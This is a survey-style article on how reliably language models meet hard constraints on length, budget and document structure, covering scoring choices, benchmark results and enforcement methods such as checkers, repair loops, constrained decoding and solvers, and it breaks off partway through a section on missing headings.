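# How reliably language models meet hard constraints on length, budget and structure, and which enforcement methods help

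## Hard constraints and how compliance is scored

A language model is a program that writes text in response to a request, called the prompt. People now ask these models for documents and plans that must meet exact requirements, such as a 250-word abstract, a grant budget under a cap, or a report with the sections a regulator prescribes. Such a requirement is a hard constraint, which an output either meets or breaks, and a near miss counts as a failure. A soft preference can be met to a degree, and the person asking would trade it against other wishes. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a staff schedule, in which the rule that a worker can take only one shift at a time is a hard constraint and two consecutive days off is a soft preference.

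Most of what follows uses the example of a client who wants a plan for renovating a village library. The hard constraints are that the plan has at most 1,000 words, has sections named Summary, Scope, Schedule, Budget and Risks, and keeps total costs to $50,000 or less. The client may also have soft preferences, such as a friendly tone and an early finish. A plan of 1,001 words breaks the word limit just as a plan of 3,000 words does, although it is much easier to fix.

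The method that uses the least compute is a single pass, in which the model generates the plan once from one prompt, with no outside check, retry or revision. How often this succeeds depends on both the model and the scoring method, and even scoring for "exact" compliance involves several decisions.

### Checkers and judges

A checker, which many papers call a "verifier", is a program that uses fixed rules to decide whether an output meets a constraint. The main automatic alternative is a judge, a second language model that evaluates the output.

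Rule-checked tests of instruction following go back to IFEval, a benchmark that Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. Its 541 prompts use 25 types of instruction, such as word counts and numbers of sections, and a simple program can check each type. The benchmark leaves out requests such as "write with a funny tone" because they have no exact standard.

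Programs check counts and sums more reliably than model judges do. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) ran model judges repeatedly on the same human-resources texts and compared their verdicts and stated reasons. The verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time, but on word-count questions the most common justification covered as little as about 19% of the runs, because the judges cited different counts. A wrong count does no harm when a text is far below its limit, but it could easily change the verdict on a text close to the limit, such as a library plan of 990 words. Shergadwala advises auditors to use code for everything a fixed rule can settle and model judges for meaning and tone. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports substantial noise even when leading models verify detailed requirements on research and coding tasks.

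A constraint is hard if the client won't accept output that violates it, whether or not a program can check for violations. For example, a client may insist that "every risk must have a workable remedy", but no simple rule can determine whether a remedy is workable.

Many checkers also use a language model to process outputs before scoring them. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of travel and shopping plans, uses a model to turn each written itinerary into structured data, which code then scores. The score can therefore vary with how the model reads the itinerary, even though the scoring rules are fixed.

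### Three checks and the choices inside them

For the library plan, the checks might look like this:

```
REQUIRED = Summary, Scope, Schedule, Budget, Risks

length_ok(plan):
    words = split the whole text at spaces and line breaks
    return count(words) <= 1000

sections_ok(plan):
    headings = all lines that start with "#", without the "#" marks
    return each name in REQUIRED appears once in headings

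budget_ok(plan):
    costs = the amount in each row of the cost table, except "Total"
    return costs is not empty and sum(costs) <= 50000

plan_ok(plan):
    return length_ok(plan) and sections_ok(plan) and budget_ok(plan)
```

Every function here depends on a choice that the client never specified, such as what counts as a word. Splitting at spaces is a common rule, and Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, includes it in the prompt so that the model and the checker use the same definition ("state-of-the-art" is one word, and so is "don't"). Other rules are just as defensible. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a computing conference, counts only strings that begin with a letter, keeping hyphenated compounds whole and excluding numerals. The corrected checker that Yuan (2026) describes in *Logical AI OS*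 ignores punctuation and counts each unbroken run of Latin letters or digits as one word.

Suppose the plan's cost table contains this row:

```
| Boiler with state-of-the-art controls | $12,500 |
```

Splitting at spaces gives eight words, since each vertical bar counts as a word. The conference study's rule gives four. Yuan's rule, applied literally, gives nine because it splits text at the hyphens and at the comma in the price. Twenty such rows would total 160, 80 and 180 words respectively, and the 100-word difference between the highest and lowest totals is a tenth of the client's allowance.

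Some limits are set in tokens, the chunks of characters that a model reads and writes. Each model family splits text differently. *Antidisestablishmentarianism* is nine tokens for Claude and five for Gemini or Grok, according to *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026). A cap on output tokens therefore does not enforce a length of 1,000 words.

Papers also differ in which text they count. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, count the complete visible output, including headings, formatting marks and any framing remarks. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) applies its word limits only to the main body, excluding title and subsection title lines. For some results, Yuan also removes pleasantries addressed to the user and exact duplicate sentences. If all visible text counts, a closing note that the plan is within the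 limit can push it over a maximum, and similar padding can help a thin text reach a minimum.

IFEval tries to address this problem with two scores. The strict score tests the response unchanged. The loose score also tests versions with the first line, the last line, or bold and italic marks removed, in every combination, and accepts the response if any version passes. It therefore accepts an answer that fails only because it opens with "Sure, here it is". Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it can also pass an answer that is too long, since deleting a line shortens the text.

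The section check is probably the more fragile, though it looks simpler. A plan fails if it sets its section names in bold without "#" marks, or if it uses the heading "Budget and costs". A plan with a heading "Risks" and nothing underneath passes. Yuan audited a checker's verdicts on structural requests (numbers of items, formats, titles) and found that only 30 of 94 "violated" verdicts were right. In 49 cases the checker had measured wrongly, for instance by failing to recognise a numbered list, and in 15 the system had misread the request. The auditors were AI models and the prompts were Chinese, so the proportions may not carry over. Vasileva found a lower error rate in an audit of 30 checkers, where about 10% of the reported failures were discrepancies, mostly caused by notes that a model had added about its own compliance. Her remedy is to have the model put its answer between markers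 and to score only the text between them.

To check the budget, the checker could use the plan's stated total, add up the listed costs, or price the items from an outside list. Suppose the rows sum to $52,400 and the last line reads "Total: $49,800". A check on the stated total passes this plan, but the pseudocode above fails it because it recomputes the sum. Recomputing is safer, since the client will pay for the items. *DeepPlanning* has separate requirements for adding up the costs correctly and for keeping the trip within the traveller's budget. If the table is incomplete, the recomputed sum can still miss quantities, tax, or a cost that appears only in the prose under "Schedule".

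Rule-based checking can still work, but two studies can report compliance with "the word limit" and measure different things. Anyone who wants a constraint enforced should write down the counting rule along with the number.

### Two pass rates

With verdicts in hand, there are two common ways to add them up. Take *m* outputs with *k* constraints each, and let s(i,j) be 1 if output *i* meets constraint *j* and 0 if it does not. Then:

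```
per-constraint pass rate = (1 / (m × k)) × Σi Σj s(i,j)

all-constraint pass rate = (1 / m) × Σi [ s(i,1) × s(i,2) × ... × s(i,k) ]
```

The per-constraint pass rate is the share of individual constraints met, averaged over all outputs. The all-constraint pass rate is the share of outputs that meet every one of their constraints, so an output that misses one constraint counts as a failure. IFEval calls these rates instruction-level and prompt-level accuracy, respectively.

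Suppose a model writes four library plans, each with three constraints, and breaks three of the twelve. The per-constraint rate is 75% wherever the failures occur. If all three are in one plan, the other three plans meet every constraint, so the all-constraint rate is also 75%. If they are in three different plans, only one plan meets every constraint and the all-constraint rate is 25%.

If failures are independent and a model meets each constraint with probability *p*, it meets all *k* with probability *p* to the power *k*. For six constraints at 95% each:

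```
0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.735
```

So a model that is right 95% of the time on each point delivers a fully compliant document about 74% of the time. With twelve constraints the figure is 54%. Working backwards, a 95% chance of meeting all six requires about 99.1% on each. Independence is an assumption, but dropping it does not rescue much in the worst case. With six constraints at 95%, the all-constraint rate can be as high as 95% if the failures always coincide and as low as 70% if they never do. (Measured success does fall as constraints accumulate.)

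Another weakness of the per-constraint rate is that it depends on how someone divides the request into constraints. If a library plan's five required sections count as one constraint, a plan that lacks only its Risks section meets two constraints of three, or 67%. If each section counts separately, the same plan meets six of seven, or 86%. The all-constraint verdict is a failure either way, and it is the relevant measure for a client who needs a document to submit. The per-constraint rate is more useful for finding out which requirement causes the trouble.

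Some benchmarks give partial credit for groups of constraints. *DeepPlanning* sorts 21 checks of whether a travel plan is workable into eight groups, and a plan earns an eighth of a point for each group in which it passes every check. Its stricter measure, case accuracy, gives a plan 1 if it passes all 21 checks and meets all the user's own requirements, and 0 otherwise.

### Scoring length

Length allows finer measurement than pass or fail, because a miss has a size and a direction. The usual measure is the relative length error:

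```
relative length error = (output length - target length) / target length
```

If the client had asked for exactly 1,000 words, a plan of 960 would have an error of −0.04, or 4% short, and one of 1,200 an error of +0.20. Both fail under exact scoring. Tolerance-based scoring with a 5% band accepts 950 to 1,050 words, so only the longer plan fails. The band is still a hard constraint if the request states it. But if the request says "about 1,000 words" and the checker's programmer picks 5%, the checker enforces a rule that the client never gave.

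Averages of the relative error need care. Plans of 800 and 1,200 words have errors of −20% and +20%, which average to zero, so a model that never hits the target can look perfectly calibrated. Taking absolute values first gives 20%. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBENCH*, a benchmark of length instructions, report this figure and also convert each error into a score out of 100:

```
if the text is too short:  score = 100 × e^(5 × error)
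otherwise:                 score = 100 × e^(-2 × error)
```

The benchmark gives a text that is 10% too short a score of 61 and one that is 10% too long a score of 82. It penalizes excess length less because a reader can delete the extra text. This is reasonable for a novel but wrong for an application form that cuts off text at the limit.

One-sided limits need separate treatment, and *LIFEBENCH* scores "equal to", "at most" and "at least" with different functions. The actual library request is for at most 1,000 words, so a 600-word plan complies despite a relative error of −40%, while a 1,001-word plan fails with an error of only +0.1%. A graded score helps show how close a model comes to the target, but it can't replace the pass rate. On one of Vasileva's measures, a 48-word text scores about 0.96 against a target of exactly 50 words, even though it fails the constraint.

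### Ways to enforce a constraint

When a single pass is not reliable enough, there are several ways to enforce the constraints from outside the model.

Filtering means generating several outputs and keeping one that passes the checker. For the library, the system might write ten plans, run `plan_ok` on each and return one that passes, or report failure if none does. Papers also call this rejection sampling, or best-of-N with a checker.

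A penalty term is an amount subtracted from an output's score for violating a constraint. The score is then used to choose among outputs or to train the model. With a $50,000 budget, for example, a plan might lose one point for every $1,000 it goes over. If the penalty is too small, the budget acts as a preference rather than a hard constraint, and a well-written plan at $51,000 can still beat a dull one at $49,000.

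In a repair loop, a checker reports violations, such as "1,140 words; no Risks section; costs sum to $52,400", and the model revises until the output passes or the allowed rounds run out. Designers have to decide what to deliver when repair fails. One strategy Yuan tests is to return the original answer.

Constrained decoding works as the model generates text, one token at a time, by blocking every token that would break a formal rule. It could force a plan to include all five headings, including Risks, correctly spelled and in order.

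A solver is a program that searches for a solution to formally stated constraints and can prove when none exists. Given a list of possible works, with their prices and which ones are essential, it could choose a set that costs no more than $50,000, and the model could then write the prose around that set.

Some requests are infeasible because their constraints cannot all be met at once, so it is useful to be able to prove that no solution exists. For example, six sentences of at least ten words each cannot fit into 50 words. A budget can also be infeasible, but recognizing this requires knowing the prices. *TREK* (2026), a benchmark of trip planning, handles this by pricing a reference plan with the same cost model that its scorer uses. It sets a tight budget at 2% to 10% above the cost of the cheapest valid plan, and an infeasible one at 55% to 92% of the lowest achievable cost. By that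 standard, $50,000 is a tight budget for the library if the cheapest adequate renovation costs $48,000. If no adequate renovation is possible below $56,000, the request is infeasible, and filtering or repair would keep failing until someone stopped it.

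## Three views of who should enforce a constraint

For the library plan, a developer could train the model to keep to 1,000 words unaided, have a checker examine each plan and send back the ones that fail, or design the system so that it cannot produce a plan over $50,000. All three approaches need someone to write the constraint as a rule that a program can apply. They differ mainly in whether the program applies the rule during training, after the model has written, or before and during the writing. Real systems often mix them, but researchers disagree about which one to rely on.

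### Training the model to comply

The case for working on the model itself rests on how pass rates combine. Vasileva found that failures within one response are nearly independent, so the chance of meeting every constraint is roughly the product of the individual pass rates. Choosing or arranging the constraints more cleverly therefore gains nothing. She also tried telling the model to plan before writing, asking it to check and revise its own output, and drawing five outputs and accepting any that passed. Planning made no consistent difference, and the other two methods raised the number of constraints a model could handle by one or two at most. She thinks such methods ease the problem without fixing its cause.

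The remaining option is to raise the pass rate for each constraint, and small improvements there compound across a whole document. However, Vasileva's evidence against outside help is limited. Her models had to find their own errors when revising, so her test provides little evidence about repair loops that use a checker. She also leaves open what constrained decoding would do.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, propose raising the individual rates through training. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a checker scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. They argue that models had learned too narrow a skill, because most did well on IFEval's 25 types of instruction but much worse on 58 new types in their benchmark, IFBench. Their training therefore uses many kinds of constraint, several in one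 prompt, with a wide range of target numbers.

*VerIF* (2025) gives some reason to expect such training to work. It reports that when a single attempt fails, models often produce a compliant answer somewhere among many samples, and it interprets this as ability that training could make reliable. A model that had learned the general skill might also meet constraints that have no checker. But training rewards only what the checker measures, and Pyatkin and colleagues found that their trained models sometimes prioritized the constraint over the task.

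### Letting an outside checker decide

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argued that language models cannot reliably make or check plans on their own. One reason they gave is that a model takes a constant amount of time to produce each token, however hard the question, while some questions need a long search. In experiments, disguising the names of actions and objects ruined the models' plans, although it makes no difference to a conventional planning program. This suggested that the models were recalling familiar plans.

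Kambhampati and colleagues argue against relying on a model to check solutions it cannot produce. Checking a solution is usually easier than finding one, but they say this matters little if the model is retrieving an approximate answer in both cases.

They do think models are good at producing ideas, and their proposal, LLM-Modulo, uses them for that. In such a system, the model drafts the library plan and a set of "critics" examines it. Hard critics, which are programs, test the length, sections and budget. Soft critics, which may be language models, assess matters such as tone. A controller merges their reports into a new prompt, and the model drafts again. The system releases a plan only when every hard critic accepts it. Experts help build the critics once for each type of task, and the client can help clarify the request. Nobody steers the model between rounds, partly because a person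 who does so can unknowingly supply the answer.

A critic is sound if it never accepts an output that breaks the constraint. With sound critics, LLM-Modulo cannot release a faulty plan, however poor the model is. It may release nothing, though, because it still depends on the model to produce a good candidate. In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) tested the proposal on travel and scheduling problems and stressed this guarantee over the gains in accuracy. They also found that a model could write the critics' code with only minor corrections, which would make the approach easier to extend.

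Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, separated the checker's contribution from the model's. They gave GPT-4 arithmetic puzzles, graph-colouring problems and two versions of a block-stacking task. When GPT-4 judged its own answers, accuracy fell on three of the four, in some cases because it rejected most of the correct answers. A sound checker raised accuracy on all four. Repeating the original prompt until the checker accepted an answer kept most of the gain, so they concluded that the checker's verdict matters more than its feedback. One exception was ordinary block stacking, where naming the first error helped considerably.

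Supporters of LLM-Modulo also argue against handing the whole problem to a solver. A solver has to search for a solution and accepts only problems that fit its formal language, while a critic only has to check a proposed solution. If the library client adds a requirement, the developer can add a critic without changing the others. Kambhampati and colleagues concede that a solver can be far more efficient where one applies.

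### Making violations impossible

Rejecting a bad output after generating it seems wasteful if the system could have prevented it. *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (2023) shows how to prevent outputs that don't match a required pattern. A program converts the pattern into a finite-state machine, a set of states with rules for moving between them as characters arrive. Before generation starts, the program works out which tokens are legal from each state. During generation, it looks up the current state and blocks any token that isn't legal there. If the pattern describes a decimal number, for example, the program blocks "A" at the start.

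*ChopChop* (2025) defines constrained decoding more generally, as generation in which the text so far always has at least one continuation that satisfies the rule. Constrained decoding is sound if every finished output satisfies the rule, and complete if every output that satisfies the rule remains possible. Completeness matters because a system could avoid all violations by producing the same valid plan every time.

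OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (August 2024) treats careful prompting and repeated requests as workarounds for models that return data in the wrong format. OpenAI instead constrained the output to the developer's format, though it also trained the model to understand complicated formats. *TreeCoder* (2025) argues for enforcement during decoding because the small code-writing models it tested failed to follow many instructions in the prompt.

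*Constrained Decoding* (October 2026) argues that if the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same, blocking invalid answers shifts probability towards the valid ones, which include the correct answer. This argument does not depend on the model being weak. According to the paper, constraining the reasoning itself helps only if the rule allows suitable reasoning.

For budgets and schedules, *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides the work differently, between a language model and a solver. Language models are good at reading a loosely worded request but poor at satisfying many constraints together, while solvers have the opposite strengths. In this system, the model turns the request into a list of steps and then into code that calls a solver. For the library, the code might contain a yes-or-no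 variable for each possible job, a rule requiring the essential jobs, and a rule limiting the total price of the selected jobs to $50,000.

Given enough time, the solver finds a solution if one exists. If none exists, it identifies constraints that conflict, such as the new roof, the accessible entrance and the spending cap. The model can then suggest raising the cap or postponing a job. When a repair loop runs out of rounds, the client can't tell whether the request was infeasible or the model failed to find a solution that exists.

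Hao (2025), in *Reliable and Generalizable Real-World Planning with LLM-based Formalized Programming*, objects that critics written in advance for one task limit how well a system transfers to others. The objection partly applies to the 2024 solver system too, since its prompts contained three worked travel examples. However, that system handled four new kinds of problem without new examples. Hao's later system uses no task-specific examples.

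### The disputed questions

The most basic dispute is whether failures are disappearing as models improve. In 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues reported that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested newer models on much harder tasks. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved slightly more tasks than the strongest conventional planning program, and only about 6% fewer when the names in the tasks were disguised. These results overturn the general claim that language models can't plan. But a model still can't guarantee that a particular plan is valid, and Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through a checker.

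The need for outside help now varies widely between models. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), a pipeline built around a formal planning language helped GPT-5.4 substantially but made almost no difference to Gemini-3-flash, which already solved nearly all the tasks. Writing under many constraints remained harder in 2026. The strongest model in Vasileva's tests met all its constraints less than half the time once a prompt contained seven.

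Another open question is whether a retry fails for the same reason as the first attempt. Suppose a model meets the library constraints on 30% of attempts. If attempts are independent, at least one of five will succeed 83% of the time. But if 30% is an average over requests the model always gets right and others it always gets wrong, retries add nothing. In Vasileva's result, five attempts produced about two-fifths of the gain that independence predicts, although nearly all the texts were different. Stechly and colleagues had more success with 15 or 25 attempts per problem, but on other tasks and with an older model. If one sample in twenty complies, that is a reason to filter samples, but *VerIF* treats such cases as a reason to train the model.

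Repair loops also depend on whether models can act on exact feedback. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) isolated this ability in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* by having checkers correctly report every remaining violation after each draft. The strongest models nearly always succeeded within eight revisions, but many weaker ones usually failed, often returning to an earlier draft word for word. *Seq@K* (2026) adds that revisions can miss the feedback, or fix one problem and break something that had passed, as when a model cuts the library plan to 1,000 words by deleting the Risks section.

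It is also unclear how often a model can translate a request into formal rules without error. Suppose the client says the library must stay open during the works. The model might write a rule that at least one room must be open each day, or a rule that the front entrance must never close, and the two rules allow different schedules. If the model omits the requirement, the solver can certify a plan that shuts the building for a month. Yuan's audit showed that checkers can contain the same kind of mistake, which can also affect training that uses them. The risk seems greater with a solver if the model writes a new translation for each request, whereas a developer can test a critic once and use it for many requests.

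The last dispute is about cost. Training is expensive for the developer, but afterwards the user pays for only one generation. Filtering multiplies the number of generations. A repair loop that keeps its whole history also sends a longer prompt each round, so plain resampling uses far fewer tokens, as Stechly and colleagues point out. According to Corrêa and colleagues, conventional planning programs typically solve their tasks in seconds on a single processor core, while language models need clusters of specialised chips. A hard search can still take very long, and Hao and colleagues stopped their solver after 30 minutes per request. Constrained decoding raises a concern about quality, because blocking tokens one step at a time without weighing where the remaining ones lead can distort the output. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) addresses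 this distortion.

### What would count against each view

The case for training would be much weaker if new models kept doing well on familiar constraints and badly on unfamiliar ones, as Pyatkin and colleagues found in 2025. It would also be weaker if a checker could bring a model with poor first drafts close to perfect compliance, because there would then be an alternative to raising the individual pass rates. Jiang and colleagues found a hint of this when they had several small models revise the same drafts to an exact length. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded far more often than the others, so skill at revision seems partly separate from skill at first drafts.

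LLM-Modulo's guarantee follows from its design, so no experiment can refute it as long as the critics are sound. Experiments could still show that the framework isn't very useful, for example if its loops often end without an output even when the request is feasible. It might also become less useful if models grow so reliable that the critics almost never reject anything. Even then, a client with a strict word limit would probably keep the word counter, since it takes almost no compute.

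The strongest evidence against solvers and constrained decoding would be a finding that their formally valid outputs break the client's actual request about as often as unaided models' outputs do. Constrained decoding would also look worse if readers consistently preferred texts that the model wrote freely and a checker then accepted.

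## How often documents miss required lengths and sections

How often a single pass fails determines whether the library client needs outside enforcement. For length, the failure rate varies greatly with the target length and with whether the request sets an exact count, a range or a cap. There is less evidence on missing sections, and much of it comes from small or older models.

### Exact counts, caps and minimums

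LIFEBENCH, which Zhang and colleagues released in May 2025, is still one of the broadest tests of length instructions. It starts from 360 writing tasks in English and Chinese: open questions, summaries, reasoning problems and creative writing. Each task comes with ten target lengths, doubling from 16 to 8,192 words (characters for Chinese), and with three kinds of instruction, "equal to", "at most" and "at least". This makes 10,800 tasks, which 26 models attempted. Six of them show the range of results:

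| Model | Average miss, "equal to" | Score, "equal to" | Score, "at most" | Score, "at least" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 13% | 75.4 | 99.5 | 97.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning on) | 33% | 61.3 | 96.5 | 93.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 60.0 | 96.1 | 95.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 49.1 | 97.0 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36% | 47.7 | 93.8 | 74.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 38.1 | 82.3 | 71.8 |

These are the graded scores out of 100 described earlier, not pass rates. Under the formula for exact targets, o3-mini's 75.4 corresponds to a text about 6% too short or 14% too long, and a score of 60 corresponds to one about 10% too short or 26% too long. On exact targets, 23 of the 26 models scored below 60. On "at most" instructions, 19 models scored above 90, but only six did so on "at least" instructions.

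Maximum lengths are easier to meet than exact or minimum lengths, partly because many of these models wrote too little when the target was long.

Scores also tended to fall as the target length grew. On exact targets of up to 128 words, o3-mini always scored above 80 and Gemini 2.5 Pro above 70. Between 256 and 2,048 words, o3-mini stayed above 70 while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 81 to 37. At 4,096 words and above, no model consistently scored more than 40, the score for a text that is 18% too short.

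Scores also tended to be lower when the source material was long. Summaries of long documents produced the lowest scores for 19 of the 26 models. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues trimmed texts to different lengths and had the models continue them, and 21 models followed the length instruction less well when the input was longer. A client who attaches a long surveyor's report to the library request might therefore get a document further from the requested length than one who describes the job in a paragraph.

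Newer models have replaced all 26 models tested, so the scores are out of date. The gap between exact targets and caps will probably last longer, since it comes partly from what the instructions ask for.

### Short ranges in 2026

Some recent models almost always stay within a generous word range on short texts. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026) asked nine models that accept images to critique 1,227 photographs from an online forum. Each model wrote three critiques per photograph, and the main prompt asked for 50 to 150 words. Seven of the models also received a version of the prompt that kept this range and listed aspects of a photograph to consider. The table gives the share of critiques within the range.

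| Model | Main prompt | Prompt with list of aspects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0% | not tested |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | not tested |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 98.5% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 91.3% | 81.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 86.8% | 33.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 49.6% | 71.6% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 47.9% | 48.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 46.6% | 22.1% |

These figures are unusually reliable because they are based on 3,681 critiques per model. Kimi-K2.6's 100% must be rounded, though, because its longest critique had 152 words. GPT-5.5 and Gemma-4-31B never exceeded 142 words.

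Every text that missed the required length was too long. Ghiasvand and colleagues capped output at 200 tokens, which stopped the weakest models at around 175 to 190 words. Without the cap, those models would have run even longer. LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B ended 92% of its critiques without final punctuation, most likely because the cap cut them off.

A model that keeps to a length limit in one prompt may miss it when the prompt asks for more content, so a single compliance rate per model can be misleading. As the second column shows, adding a list of things to consider, with the word range unchanged, cut InternVL3-8B's rate by more than half. Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model, lost 13 percentage points, though LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B did better with the list.

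A range of 50 to 150 words is also wide. A client who wanted the library plan's Summary to fall within it could probably trust any of the three best models, but the results don't show whether those models could hit exactly 100 words. For a range of 30 to 60 words, the study gives average lengths but no pass rates. The models' averages ran from 48 words to 118, about twice the maximum. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-397B both averaged just under 50.

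The exact-count results for Gemini in Zhan and colleagues' wording study are a poor guide to how well Gemini counts. Gemini 3.1 met a target of exactly 5 words 21.6% of the time and a target of 12 words 0% of the time. Its saved outputs averaged fewer than three words whatever the target, and about a tenth were empty. The researchers found no sign of interface errors or truncation, but they left both Gemini models out of their main comparisons.

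### Long targets and variation between runs

For long documents, a client also needs to know whether repeating a prompt will give a similar length. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, measured this by running each instruction five times. Their main measure of variation is the standard deviation of the lengths divided by their mean, so a value of 45% means the typical spread is nearly half the average length.

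One task asked for 100 sections and, judging by the reported accuracy figures, a total of 20,000 words. No model came close to that length. LongWriter-8B, which was specially trained for long texts, averaged 6,320 words with a variation of 45%. GPT-4o mini averaged 959 words with a variation of 34%, and DeepSeek-V3 averaged 1,854 words with a variation of 2%.

Low variation doesn't mean that a model meets the required length. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's output varied least on this task, at 1.9%, because it stopped after two sections and about 176 words every time. He et al. call this "pseudo-stability". Filtering can't help with such a model because all of its outputs are too short.

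The results were similar for a continuous novel with no required sections. When the target exceeded 10,000 words, GPT-4o mini and LongWriter-8B began to return very short and often truncated texts. Qwen2.5-7B wrote more but still fell short of the target, and the length of its output varied widely from run to run.

He and colleagues also report results on LongBench-Write, an older benchmark that groups tasks by requested length. GPT-4o's length score was 91.0 out of 100 for targets under 500 words and 5.6 for targets between 4,000 and 20,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 87.0 to 26.0. *LARFT* (2026), a paper on training models to follow length instructions, gives the scoring formula. Under it, a text with a third of the requested words or fewer scores zero, and a score of 26 corresponds to about 40% of the requested length.

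The volatility study appeared in 2026 but tested models from 2024 and early 2025. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) gives some idea of the progress since then. To compare very long texts statistically with human writing, its researchers asked OpenAI models for more than 200,000 tokens in 20 parts. GPT-4o mini's essays averaged about 28,000 characters, with a standard deviation of 28% of the mean, while GPT-5's averaged about 313,000, with a standard deviation of 4%.

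GPT-5 wrote eleven times as much and was far more consistent. But at roughly four characters per token, its essays came to about 80,000 tokens, well under half the target. The spread is between 30 different texts, so it isn't strictly comparable with the variation between repeated runs. None of these studies gave GPT-6 or a Claude Fable model an exact long target.

### A stated cap of 3,000 words

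*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models, including those newer ones, on military planning under a word limit. Each model read ten to twelve documents about a fictional crisis and wrote a brief covering twelve topics under clear headings. The researchers told the models to be thorough and specific but not to exceed 3,000 words, and warned that any text beyond the limit would not count. They cut off the excess, and a model judge then graded the rest against requirements written by experts.

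The paper's appendix gives the briefs' lengths before they were cut. In the main comparison of 16 models, 255 of 540 briefs (47%) ran over the cap. With four related models included, the total is 289 of 660 (44%). The rate for individual models ranged from 0% for seven of the twenty to 100% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Model | Briefs over the cap | Mean words before cutting | Content score (1 = perfect) |
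|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 23 of 30 | 3,315 | 0.574 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27 of 30 | 3,654 | 0.514 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 50 | 2,333 | 0.485 |
| Kimi K3 | 10 of 30 | 2,819 | 0.481 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 30 | 2,392 | 0.460 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 39 of 50 | 2,811 | 0.428 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 30 | 2,034 | 0.393 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 of 30 | 5,239 | 0.371 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 50 | 2,090 | 0.340 |

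Claude Fable 5.1's mean is misleadingly low because a content filter stopped nine of its 50 briefs partway through. Those nine presumably make up most of its briefs under the cap.

Here, more capable models weren't consistently better at staying within the cap, though in the photograph study the models that kept to the word range were generally the more capable ones. Claude Opus 5 scored well above Claude Sonnet 5 on content but exceeded the cap in 27 of 30 briefs, while Sonnet 5 never did. More reasoning didn't help either. Gemini 3.8 Flash exceeded the cap in all 30 briefs at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and its briefs got longer as effort increased.

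The request itself may partly explain the overruns, because twelve topics, exact names and figures, and a source for every point are a lot to fit into 3,000 words. The counting rule could also matter for models that were close to the limit, such as GPT-5.6 Luna, which averaged 3,034 words, but it can't explain an average of 5,239.

GPT-6 Astra stayed well below the 3,000-word cap, and its longest brief had 2,504 words. Leaving that much room is a safe way to meet a maximum, but a client can't tell from these briefs whether the model could write exactly 3,000 words.

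The benchmark also penalizes over-length briefs less than many clients would. If a model writes 3,654 words, the benchmark cuts the end of the brief and scores the rest. If a funder rejected every over-length application unread, three of Claude Opus 5's 30 briefs would have been valid, compared with all 50 of GPT-6 Astra's, even though Opus 5 has the higher content score. Cutting the text guarantees the length but removes whatever the model put last. Gemini 3.8 Flash lost more than 40% of its words this way.

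Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also ran every model without the cap. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 0.485 to 0.562, and its briefs grew to 7,084 words on average. The cap had not cut text from any of its earlier briefs, so the gain must have come from what it added. Eighteen of the twenty models improved, and the average gain across all twenty was 0.098. Claude Opus 5 moved from third place to first, with a score of 0.699.

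The two models that did slightly worse without the cap, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, wrote fewer than 1,800 words even when they had no limit. So a strict cap makes most models leave out content. Someone who reads for quality could therefore see a mild overrun as harmless, and a client has reason to choose the limit carefully before enforcing it.

### Missing sections

Rule-based checks of required headings are less common than word counts. Barbour and Zhan (2026), in *Inference-Time Feedback for Reasoning Controllability in Diffusion Language Models*, ran one on short scientific plans. They wrote 50 prompts on topics such as gene editing and survival analysis. Each answer needed the headings Goal, Controls, Readout, Analysis and Pitfalls in that order, two to four bullet points under every heading except Goal, no repetition, and a marker at the end. A program marked each requirement as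 pass or fail.

They compared ordinary language models, which write from left to right, with diffusion models, which refine the whole text over several rounds. The pass rates for single drafts were low:

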